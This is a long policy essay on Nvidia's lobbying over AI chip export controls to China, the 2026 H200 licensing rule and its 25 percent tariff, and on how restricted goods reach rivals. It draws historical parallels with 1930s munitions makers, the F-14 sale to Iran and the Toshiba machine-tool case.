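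The first-quarter filing for 2026 lists five lobbyists, four of whom had worked in Congress or the executive branch. One had been legislative director to Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committee responsible for export controls. The lobbyists approached both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the National Security Council about several bills. The Chip Security Act aims to make exported chips easier to track, the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to cloud use, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more say over chip licences. Companies must name the bills in these filings but don't have to disclose whether they supported or opposed them.

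These sums are small for Nvidia. At the pace of its last reported quarter, its gross profit on licensed chip sales to China would cover its entire 2025 lobbying budget in about six hours. Nvidia could spend far more, so the amounts are a poor measure of how much it wanted to win. They also leave out Jensen Huang's meetings with the president, which probably mattered more than anything the company's lobbyists did.

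### The GAIN AI Act and the "doomers"

The hardest fight of 2025 was over the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed requiring makers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. In October the Senate included the proposal in its version of the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts measures that might fail alone.

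Nvidia answered that it never deprived American customers in order to serve foreign ones, so the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. It also blamed the bill on "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and tied them to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Several groups that campaigned for chip controls do worry about catastrophe, but the label fitted Banks badly, since he called the measure "America First" and promoted it on Steve Bannon's podcast. The label also did not settle whether American buyers were waiting for chips.

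Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported a bill that would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for the company's chips. In 1987, by contrast, Toshiba's American customers defended the company because they depended on its parts. Nvidia's customers depended on its chips too, but the chips were scarce, so sales to China left fewer for them to buy.

Congress nevertheless left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited Nvidia with a massive victory. Within a week President Trump announced he would allow H200 sales to China.

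The fight resumed in July 2026, when the Senate put the AI OVERWATCH Act into its new defence bill. According to Mills (2026), who draws on Politico's reporting in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House by September to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the act. They repeated Huang's argument that restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. Mills calls this argument plausible but notes that it matches the companies' revenue interests.

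### How far company pressure explains the policy

Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Huang had largely convinced Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that selling China less powerful chips was good for security. If so, Nvidia changed their minds, or at least gave them reasons. But David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI from January 2025, made the same case in public and had his own reasons for believing it. Trump had long liked trade deals that brought money to the Treasury, and he attached a 25 percent charge to the H200 sales. Officials with these views might have approved the sales even if Nvidia had not lobbied.

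Critics suspect that money influenced the approval. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, and Representative Richard Neal wrote that the approval came only after Huang and Nvidia had directed at least $26 million toward Trump's personal priorities, such as the White House ballroom. The letter relies on press reports and opened an investigation, so it shows at most that the money came before the approval. That order doesn't prove influence, because a company also has good reason to give to a president who already agrees with it.

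Washington has also acted against Nvidia's interests several times. It stopped sales of the H20 chip for three months in 2025, and its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres could cost the company tens of billions of dollars. Caputo and Curi's sources told them that Trump authorised action in May, August and November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting chips to China, and that Lutnick's Commerce Department failed to carry it out each time. Lutnick reportedly objected that the curbs would start a trade war with China. The department denied part of this account, and the sources were officials who opposed Lutnick in the dispute.

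If they are right, the episode resembles 1932 and 1933, when one department wanted an embargo and another did not. Such a dispute helps a firm that opposes a new limit, because the firm needs only one official to delay it, whether or not the firm persuaded him to.

Nvidia also reportedly approached the people enforcing the rules. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted Commerce investigators in August 2025 and cited an under secretary's permission. The investigators were examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer. The department said it had acted "strictly by the book". No charges have been made public, and the contact could have been an ordinary exchange between a supplier's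 lawyer and investigators. Lobbying disclosures don't help to judge it, because they describe attempts to change laws and policy in general terms and seldom cover particular conversations.

Better evidence may come from internal documents. According to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said at the hearing on 3 December 2026 that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its relevant documents and correspondence. Wyden and Neal made the same request of the Commerce Department. The Nye Committee based its case on such correspondence, and without it outsiders can mostly just compare what Nvidia asked for with what it got.

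### AI companies on both sides

Unlike the arms makers of the 1930s, some AI companies lobby for limits on their trade. According to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Anthropic lobbied the Bureau of Industry and Security on export controls and Congress on the GAIN AI Act in the third quarter of 2025, when its quarterly lobbying spending first reached $1 million.

Anthropic's quarrel with Nvidia became public in spring 2025. On 30 April Anthropic called for tighter export controls and stronger enforcement, citing smugglers who had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Anthropic's reply that national security was bigger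 than any single company's interest.

Both companies were partly right about the smugglers. Chinese customs had reported goods hidden in a fake belly and in a shipment of lobsters, but these seem to have been ordinary processors and old graphics cards. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of how AI chips reach China.

Nvidia's accusation about motives deserves more weight. Anthropic has no sales in China to lose, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Microsoft and Amazon also stood to gain from the bill they supported. In 2025, the companies' positions roughly matched their commercial interests, with sellers opposing the controls and buyers supporting them.

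Anthropic took some risk by criticizing a new investor's business. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it, and two months later Amodei publicly compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Whether export controls work doesn't depend on either company's motives.

### Spending on AI safety law

The companies are less neatly divided over laws that would bind model developers. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, nearly double its spending a year before, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article. Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. Meta, which develops its own models, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than both laboratories together,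 according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. These totals also cover lobbying on copyright, defence contracts and data centres, and nobody outside the companies can say how much went to safety.

The AI suppliers' positions are clearer at the state level. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the governor signed it. OpenAI had urged him to treat companies that complied with federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules, which would have reduced the state law's effect.

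Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

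Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic donated to the other side, but early commitments favored the side against regulation by at least five to one.

The larger side did not always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although much of the industry had wanted the ban. That December, the defence bill omitted both the GAIN AI Act and a renewed attempt to override state AI laws. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. The industry, like Toshiba before it, did get a milder bill when New York's governor signed Bores's bill the same month, after changes that brought it closer to California's law.

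Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to capture the regulators. The California law put little burden on Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, and it did not shield the company from small start-ups, which are exempt from most of the law's requirements. Support for a rule that is easy to meet is weak evidence of motive. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposes would burden a leading developer far more than one that is catching up. If Anthropic uses its money and political influence to get it passed, its lobbying will be much harder to explain as self-interest.

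## How governments come to depend on their suppliers' foreign sales

The munitions companies' lobbying worked best on officials who already wanted the trade to continue, and the War Department had a standing reason to want it. The Army bought few munitions between wars but expected to need enormous quantities if another war came, so it relied on foreign customers to keep the makers in business in the meantime.

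The Nye Committee found that the War Department encouraged American companies to sell modern equipment abroad so that they would stay in business and be available in another war, and that it considered this more important than guarding secrets. General Ruggles, an Army ordnance officer, said it was "vastly more important to encourage the du Pont Co. to continue" making military propellants than to protect the secrets of their manufacture. The companies constantly pressed the department to let them export the latest American improvements, and it usually agreed. They also sent plans of important new machines to their foreign agents before the department had released them.

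The committee thought this put the country in an "anomalous position". The military services often helped a company develop an improvement, which presumably gave the United States an advantage. The company needed orders to survive, so the department let it sell the improvement abroad, and the advantage disappeared. The services then needed something better, and the same companies made it.

The case for exports is largely that they spread overheads. Suppose a gunpowder factory costs $10 million a year to keep open and the Army buys 1,000 tons a year, so each ton includes $10,000 of overhead. If foreign buyers take another 1,000 tons, the overhead falls to $5,000 a ton. The Army saves $5 million a year and has a larger trained workforce to draw on in a war. That saving shows up in every annual budget, but the harm from revealing secrets to foreign buyers is felt only if one of them becomes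 an enemy, perhaps under a different government.

The Army's worry was reasonable. In 1917 the United States had so little munitions capacity that its troops in France fought largely with French artillery and aircraft. British and French orders in 1939 and 1940 then helped pay for factories that later armed the United States. But Britain and France were about to become allies, so their orders are weak evidence in favor of selling to rivals.

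The committee found that government departments had helped companies make foreign sales even when the goods would come from plants in England or Italy, so some of the support for exports did nothing for American factories. It also said that Americans who bought South American bonds had in effect financed some of the arms sales, and that they lost their money when the bonds defaulted. Government-owned plants, which four of the seven senators wanted, would have removed much of the need for exports, but Congress would have had to pay for the idle capacity openly.

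### Grumman, Iran and the F-14

After 1945 the same argument helped to arm Iran, which later became an enemy of the United States. Grumman, an aircraft maker on Long Island, had agreed to build the F-14 fighter for the US Navy at fixed prices, and by the early 1970s inflation had turned the contract into a heavy loss. In May 1972 President Nixon promised the Shah of Iran access to the newest American fighters, and in 1974 the Shah ordered 80 F-14s.

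In August 1974 the Senate voted against letting the Navy lend Grumman more money. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, then lent the company $75 million, and American banks lent a larger sum. The Navy's supply of its best fighter, the F-14, now depended partly on credit from a foreign customer. The Navy badly wanted the aircraft and might well have found another way to pay for it, so the common claim that the Shah saved the F-14 probably goes too far.

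Iran had received 79 F-14 fighters and a stock of long-range Phoenix missiles by the time of its 1979 revolution. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would learn how the missile worked, which made the Navy's improved version more urgent. When the Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had many of them shredded to keep spare parts from reaching Iran, and Congress later banned sales of the parts.

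Iran was a friendly state when it placed the order, so nobody involved was knowingly arming a rival. But Grumman's need for the money made officials less likely to ask whether Iran would stay friendly.

### Washington's share of chip sales

The same argument does not fully apply to Nvidia. Its licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of revenue in the quarter before it halted them, and it had more orders from elsewhere than it could easily fill. The US government gained a more direct interest in the Chinese sales by taking a share of the proceeds.

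In August 2025 BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. Former officials objected that Washington was trading security decisions for money. American governments had previously refused to bargain with Beijing over export controls, but that summer the administration had also dropped licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets.

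The 15 percent share raised almost nothing. The government published no regulation for collecting it. Nvidia also reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the following quarter, because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent. The same terms would apply to AMD and Intel, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. The government's share was ten percentage points higher than it had been for the H20, and the H200 has more than six times the H20's arithmetic performance.

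### The January 2026 rule

Trump's announcement required a change in the licensing rules, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had been reviewing applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, moved these applications to case-by-case review if the exporter met a list of conditions.

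| Subject | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Performance | The chip is already on sale in the United States and falls below set limits on processing power and memory speed |
| American supply | The exports delay no American orders and take no factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users |
| Volume | Shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half the number shipped to American users of the same chip |
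| Buyer | The sale breaks no rule on military use, and the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access |
| Remote users | The exporter lists any with ties to China, Russia, Iran or several other countries |
| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States confirms the chip's specifications, if necessary by sampling |

More powerful chips still faced a presumption of denial, as did shipments to Chinese-owned companies outside China and shipments to China from outside the United States.

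The conditions on supply and volume addressed the complaint behind the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put American buyers first. The rule relied on the exporter to certify that those buyers were not waiting for chips, while the bill would have given them a right to the chips. BIS said it would routinely check these certificates. But Nvidia knows far more than any official about its order book and factory allocations, so the government still depended heavily on what the company told it.

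None of the conditions concerned how the buyer would develop AI. A Chinese laboratory could use licensed H200s to train a frontier model without any safety testing and still comply with the rule. Officials could have made safety testing or protection of the model's weights a condition of the licence, although enforcing either inside China would have been difficult.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and equivalent AMD chips across 21 applications. The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, according to House committee figures reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The approved chips have about as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties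 to the Chinese military, could buy a total of 272,000. Deliveries were much smaller because Beijing limited imports.

### A tariff on chips bound for China

The government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff, even though it is charging for exports to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and without the rule Nvidia could ship it straight to China. Because the rule requires testing in the United States, the chips must enter the country and incur the tariff. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, a refund known as drawback, but the accounting firm EY (2026) notes that this tariff allows none.

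Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. His proclamation exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public agencies and most other domestic uses, so the tariff applied mainly to chips going abroad.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes three legal difficulties. Section 232 is meant for imports that threaten security, but these chips enter the country only because the government requires it. The government also announced the first version of the arrangement four months before the Commerce Department reported on the supposed threat. Finally, the study suggests that a court might see the government as adjusting imports in order to impose tariffs,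 rather than imposing tariffs in order to adjust imports.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The administration imposed the tariff under a different law, but the ban may be worded broadly enough to cover the tariff. No court seems to have interpreted the ban.

A more basic problem is that the Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has read this broadly. It struck down a tax on the shipping documents for exports and taxes on policies insuring them at sea, but allowed a general income tax on a company that mostly exported. The government may also charge exporters for a service, but the charge must roughly match their use of it, and a quarter of a chip's value has little to do with the cost of a laboratory test.

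The administration can argue that the tariff isn't strictly a tax on exports, because it could apply to a few chips for domestic use and wouldn't apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China. Its supporters can add that it encourages companies to move production home. If companies did so, however, the government would lose its revenue from the sales, and the Export Clause would stop it from taxing the American-made chips directly.

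The objections to the tariff look strong, particularly the constitutional one, but a court may never rule on them. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs, and even if they won, the government could refuse them licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see company records. Congress could prohibit the arrangement, and the study suggests that how Congress responds may settle the matter in practice.

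### What the charge does to the decision

In the earlier example, the supplier makes a $6 billion profit on a $10 billion order, and the sale does $20 billion of harm if the rival has no other source. A 25 percent charge on the order moves $2.5 billion of that profit to the Treasury and leaves the supplier $3.5 billion. The country's total gain is still $6 billion, so the sale still makes it better off only if the replacement share, r, is above 0.7.

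The charge can change what officials decide, however, depending on which gains they count.

| Gain that officials count | Amount | They approve if r is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Treasury's share only | $2.5 billion | 0.875 |
| The supplier's remaining profit and the Treasury's share | $6 billion | 0.7 |
| The supplier's original profit and the Treasury's share | $8.5 billion | 0.575 |

Officials who count only the Treasury's gain are stricter than the country's interest requires. But the charge makes them more willing to approve the sale, because without it, and leaving ordinary taxes aside, they would have approved only if r were 1. Adding the Treasury's share to the original profit counts $2.5 billion twice, unless Chinese buyers pay the whole charge on top of the old price. That could happen when chips are scarce, and the country would then gain $8.5 billion.

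The charge has to match the harm a sale causes if its purpose is to make the supplier pay for that harm, as an economist might argue. If r were 0.2, the sale would add $16 billion of harm, so the charge would have to be 160 percent of the price, which would stop the sale. A flat 25 percent charge matches the harm only when r is 0.875, yet it applies to every approved buyer, however dangerous.

The federal government hardly depends on this money. It collects more than $5 trillion a year, so $2.5 billion would be about 0.05 percent of its revenue. A 25 percent charge on the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold to China under licence in its last reported quarter would raise at most $600 million. The charge probably matters more as something a president can announce, since voters can understand a payment to the Treasury more easily than a small change in China's computing power.

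### Supercomputers, Intel and exports of American AI

The US government also depends on Nvidia in ways that have little to do with the company's Chinese sales. In October 2025 Huang announced that Nvidia would help to build seven new supercomputers for the Department of Energy, including one planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia's chips will also run new machines at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. The government also uses AMD chips, which run the Livermore weapons laboratory's El Capitan, the supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024. But AMD sells to China under the same rules as Nvidia, so buying from it would still leave the government with a supplier that has Chinese interests.

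The US government has also become an investor in the industry. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, and the next month Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. If Intel sold AI chips to China on the H200 terms, the government could decide on the licence, collect the charge and share in the profit as an owner.

In July 2025 the US administration adopted a policy of exporting the country's "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to countries that joined an American AI alliance. China was not an intended customer. But the Commerce Department promotes these exports and also restricts them through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It promoted exports in the 1920s too, when it drew up reservations to the draft Geneva arms convention after considering the manufacturers' objections.

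The two duties conflict most over foreign data centres, because a centre that buys American chips under the export policy may rent them to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule against such rentals makes the American package less attractive to the centres' owners.

### Huang's return to Nvidia

The government's concern for Nvidia was most visible while Huang was out of office. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a Chinese businesswoman whom American agencies reportedly suspected of spying. The FBI was investigating. Five days later he offered to return, and the board unanimously refused, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

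Trump then posted that rehiring Huang would be best for the company and the country, and asked Vice President JD Vance to speak to Huang and work with the board. Vance sought assurances for the directors that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that Huang was not facing criminal charges. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Trump first checked with his attorney general and his intelligence chief. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman) cites a Semafor report that Trump also dialled into a board meeting.

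The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nvidia said the government's input had made the directors confident that his return posed no national security risk. It also said that it would continue its own investigation of the reported foreign intelligence effort against him, and that it had set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance. *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a governance expert who thought the outcome became inevitable once the directors no longer feared legal trouble.

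The New York Times reported that Trump acted despite concerns within his own national security agencies, according to an extract in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). That makes the assurance hard for outsiders to assess. The officials who gave it may have seen evidence that cleared Huang, but the president they worked for had already said what he wanted, and other officials were still investigating.

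Concern about the economy seems the most likely motive for Trump's effort to reinstate Huang. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reported that officials described the motive that way, and Trump said the fall in Nvidia's share price had made the directors easier to persuade. The shares rose more than 30 percent on the day Huang returned. Nvidia had made up about 8 percent of the S&P 500 index a year earlier, so a fall in its price hurts millions of people's retirement savings. Du Pont mattered to the War Department because the Army would need its powder in a war, but no arms maker of the 1930s had comparable influence on the stock market.

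A government that worries about Nvidia's share price has a reason to be lenient about the company's trade with China, particularly if critics are right that Chinese demand brings in up to a fifth of its revenue. Even so, the administration issued its costly rule on foreign data centres on 16 November, when the shares were already under pressure.

### The administration's case for the sales

Trump has defended the sales mainly on economic grounds. When he announced the H200 decision, he wrote that it would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers (Trump, 2025). He complained that his predecessor, Joe Biden, had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted.

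The manufacturing claim is weak, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The complaint about degraded chips is partly fair. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, with slower links between chips, and each tightening of the rules led to another redesign. But DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, so Chinese customers did want it. Sales of the H800 suggest that the earlier controls were too loose at least as much as that controls waste money.

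The Bureau of Industry and Security has made a stronger argument. In its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This argument is close to Huang's view that China should go on using American technology, and Beijing's refusal of most of the chips has weakened it.

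BIS also argued that its conditions would keep China's advanced computing power from exceeding America's. The cap on volume limits China's share of any one chip, and American buyers also have newer chips. But some of the harm from a sale depends on how much computing power the rival has, regardless of how much the United States has. An army that needs a certain number of chips to analyse its satellite images gains from reaching that number even if its opponent has ten times as many.

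Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that the proper restrictions were in place and that sales of older chips needed no further ones. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, which is good evidence that officials were not simply maximising the government's revenue. The published totals do not show, however, whether officials turned away the most dangerous buyers.

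## How restricted goods reach a rival despite the rules

Officials can judge only the sales for which someone requests a licence. Chinese companies also get American computing power without a licence application, sometimes legally. For example, a supplier can design a chip that falls just under a limit, or a customer can rent access to restricted chips in a third country. The illegal routes depend on diversion, the movement of a controlled good from its declared buyer to a forbidden one.

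| Route | Legal? | What the supplier can see | What it gains by not looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design just under a limit | Yes | Everything, since it made the product for that market | Nothing, because it has nothing to overlook |
| Remote access in a third country | Mostly, until November 2026 | The data centre, and its tenants if it asks | Demand from customers it may not ship to |
| False end user | No | The buyer's papers, and whether the order suits the buyer's business | The profit, and a defence if officials find out |
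| Intermediaries | Not if the goods go on to a forbidden buyer | Its own distributors, but not always their customers | Large sales without the cost of checking each buyer |
| Smuggling | No | Little, unless it can locate the goods after delivery | The original sale |

### Chips designed under the limit

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast links to neighbouring chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service, and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so good engineers could evidently work around the slower links.

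BIS closed that gap in late 2023 by basing its limits on processing power alone, both in total and relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is far weaker than the H100 at arithmetic but has faster memory. The new limits did not cover memory speed, which matters most for running a trained model, so the H20 suited Chinese companies with many users to serve. BIS did not restrict it until April 2025, about 17 months after Nvidia announced it.

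Nvidia did all this openly, and it could fairly argue that a government that sets a limit has accepted whatever falls below it. But Nvidia knew better than the officials what a chip just under the limit could do. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit so that China could use it for AI, she would restrict that chip the next day.

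The company was also under pressure from Beijing. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese antitrust terms set in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, and that in September 2025 the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of breaking them. A company that supplies both markets can therefore be required by one country's law to make sales that the other's law forbids. A chip designed to fall just under the American limit partly satisfies both governments.

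In the 1930s suppliers did not need to redesign anything, because the neutrality law of 1935 banned arms sales to countries at war but left out oil, copper and steel. The Nye Committee found that during the war with Ethiopia, considerable quantities of these goods were going to Italy, and that some of the exporters had investments there. An attempt in 1936 to limit such exports to normal levels failed in Congress.

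Rules that restrict named companies can also stop applying to a business once it is sold. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, reportedly along with some research teams and technology. BIS did not put Honor on its list of restricted companies, so Honor could go back to working with American firms.

### Renting chips in a third country

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Indonesia. Nvidia had sold them to a server maker, which sold the servers to the telecoms company Indosat. Indosat rented time on them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Apparently no step broke American law at the time, because renting time on a chip over a network did not count as exporting it.

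The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited this practice. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it took 18 months to produce a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

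"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. The H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would have reached almost three times the threshold, and INF Tech's Blackwell chips more than seven times.

Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot escape the rule by splitting a cluster between linked buildings. A Chinese customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training a large model, but the customer could easily divide the work of answering users among them.

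Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future restrictions. The rule also includes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable, so suppliers who thought those rentals were legal may still have to defend that view.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. The press release also said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This fits reports that the Commerce Department had been slow to act.

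Remote access is easier to control than shipped chips. An operator in Indonesia can cut off a Chinese customer in minutes, whereas nobody can recall a chip from Shanghai. The operator could in principle refuse to host a dangerous training run. But these controls work only if the operator wants to know what its customers are doing, and it makes its money by renting out as much computing power as it can. Nvidia can ask a data centre who its tenants will be before selling it chips, but until November 2026 the answer rarely affected whether the sale was legal, so Nvidia had little to gain by asking.

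### The Chaco embargo and Curtiss-Wright

Arms makers also looked to third countries as a way around embargoes. The Nye Committee found that American and European companies had violated the embargo on arms to China that the Nanking government had requested. The companies had often considered shipping through Europe and Panama to evade it, but the committee did not report in its findings that any shipment took either route.

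On 28 May 1934 Congress allowed President Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were fighting over the Chaco, and he did so the same day. Older treaties protected exports to the two countries, so the ban covered sales made inside the United States, which left room to argue about where and when a sale had taken place. Mayrink-Veiga, a Brazilian firm that acted for many munitions companies, suggested sending planes to Europe first and said the aircraft makers Curtiss and Bellanca did this. The remark is weak evidence against Bellanca, because an agent urging a client to take a risk has reason to claim that competitors already do the same, but the government had better evidence against Curtiss.

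In January 1936 a federal grand jury indicted the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation and others for conspiring to sell Bolivia fifteen machine guns. The defendants first challenged the law itself, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally given the president its power to make law, and a lower court agreed. On 21 December 1936 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to one. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the president was the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations, so Congress could give him wider discretion over foreign trade than over domestic matters. Later presidents cited the opinion to support much broader powers. The company pleaded guilty in 1940, more than four years after the fighting in the Chaco had ended.

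Curtiss-Wright knew who its customer was, and in the scheme Mayrink-Veiga described, the seller chose the indirect route. With AI chips, the buyer usually arranges the route, and the supplier may learn of it late or not at all.

### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

Toshiba Machine also knew its customer when it agreed in 1981 to supply the Soviet Union with milling machines that could shape large ship propellers by moving their cutting tools along nine axes. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. Such machines were on a common list of forbidden exports that the United States, its European allies and Japan kept through CoCom, a committee in Paris. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983, and Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller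 ones in 1984.

An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The Japanese police acted only in 1987, after American officials pressed the matter, and by then the time limit for prosecuting the main shipments had run out. In 1988 a Tokyo court gave two employees suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, or about $16,000, on business worth roughly $17 million. The American import ban cost Toshiba Machine more, even though lobbying by its parent company had softened the wider penalties.

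American officials argued that smoother propellers had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. The submarines did become much quieter in the 1980s. Estimates of the cost to the United States of recovering its advantage ranged from about $1 billion to $30 billion or more, depending largely on how much of the improvement the estimator attributed to the machines.

The timing counts against the higher figures, because the Soviet navy had brought quieter submarines into service in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow until 1985, had probably also revealed how easily the United States could track the older boats. Propellers are only one source of noise, and the Soviet Union could make engines and gears quieter without the Japanese machines. Norwegian police later reported that other European companies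 had sold the Soviet Union comparable equipment, which would mean the replacement share was well above zero. The machines probably helped, but only the Soviet shipyards could have measured how much.

### Western chips in Russian weapons

Most of the chips in Russian weapons reached Russia indirectly, through distributors and resellers whom the manufacturers did not always know. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons and military systems recovered in Ukraine. American companies had designed most of them. Many were ordinary chips also used in cars and household appliances. Russia could have bought some of them legally before the invasion.

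A US Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal examined the chipmakers AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments in 2024. Its staff concluded that the companies had done too little to check their distributors and had been slow to follow up signs of diversion. At a hearing that September, executives replied that the companies had stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and that resellers had moved the chips without their approval.

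The companies' defence has some force, because a manufacturer that sells billions of chips, many for a few dollars or less, cannot track each one. But it can notice when orders through a distributor in a small country jump just after a neighbouring country comes under sanctions. Searching for such patterns costs money and loses sales, and the companies had no commercial reason to do it thoroughly.

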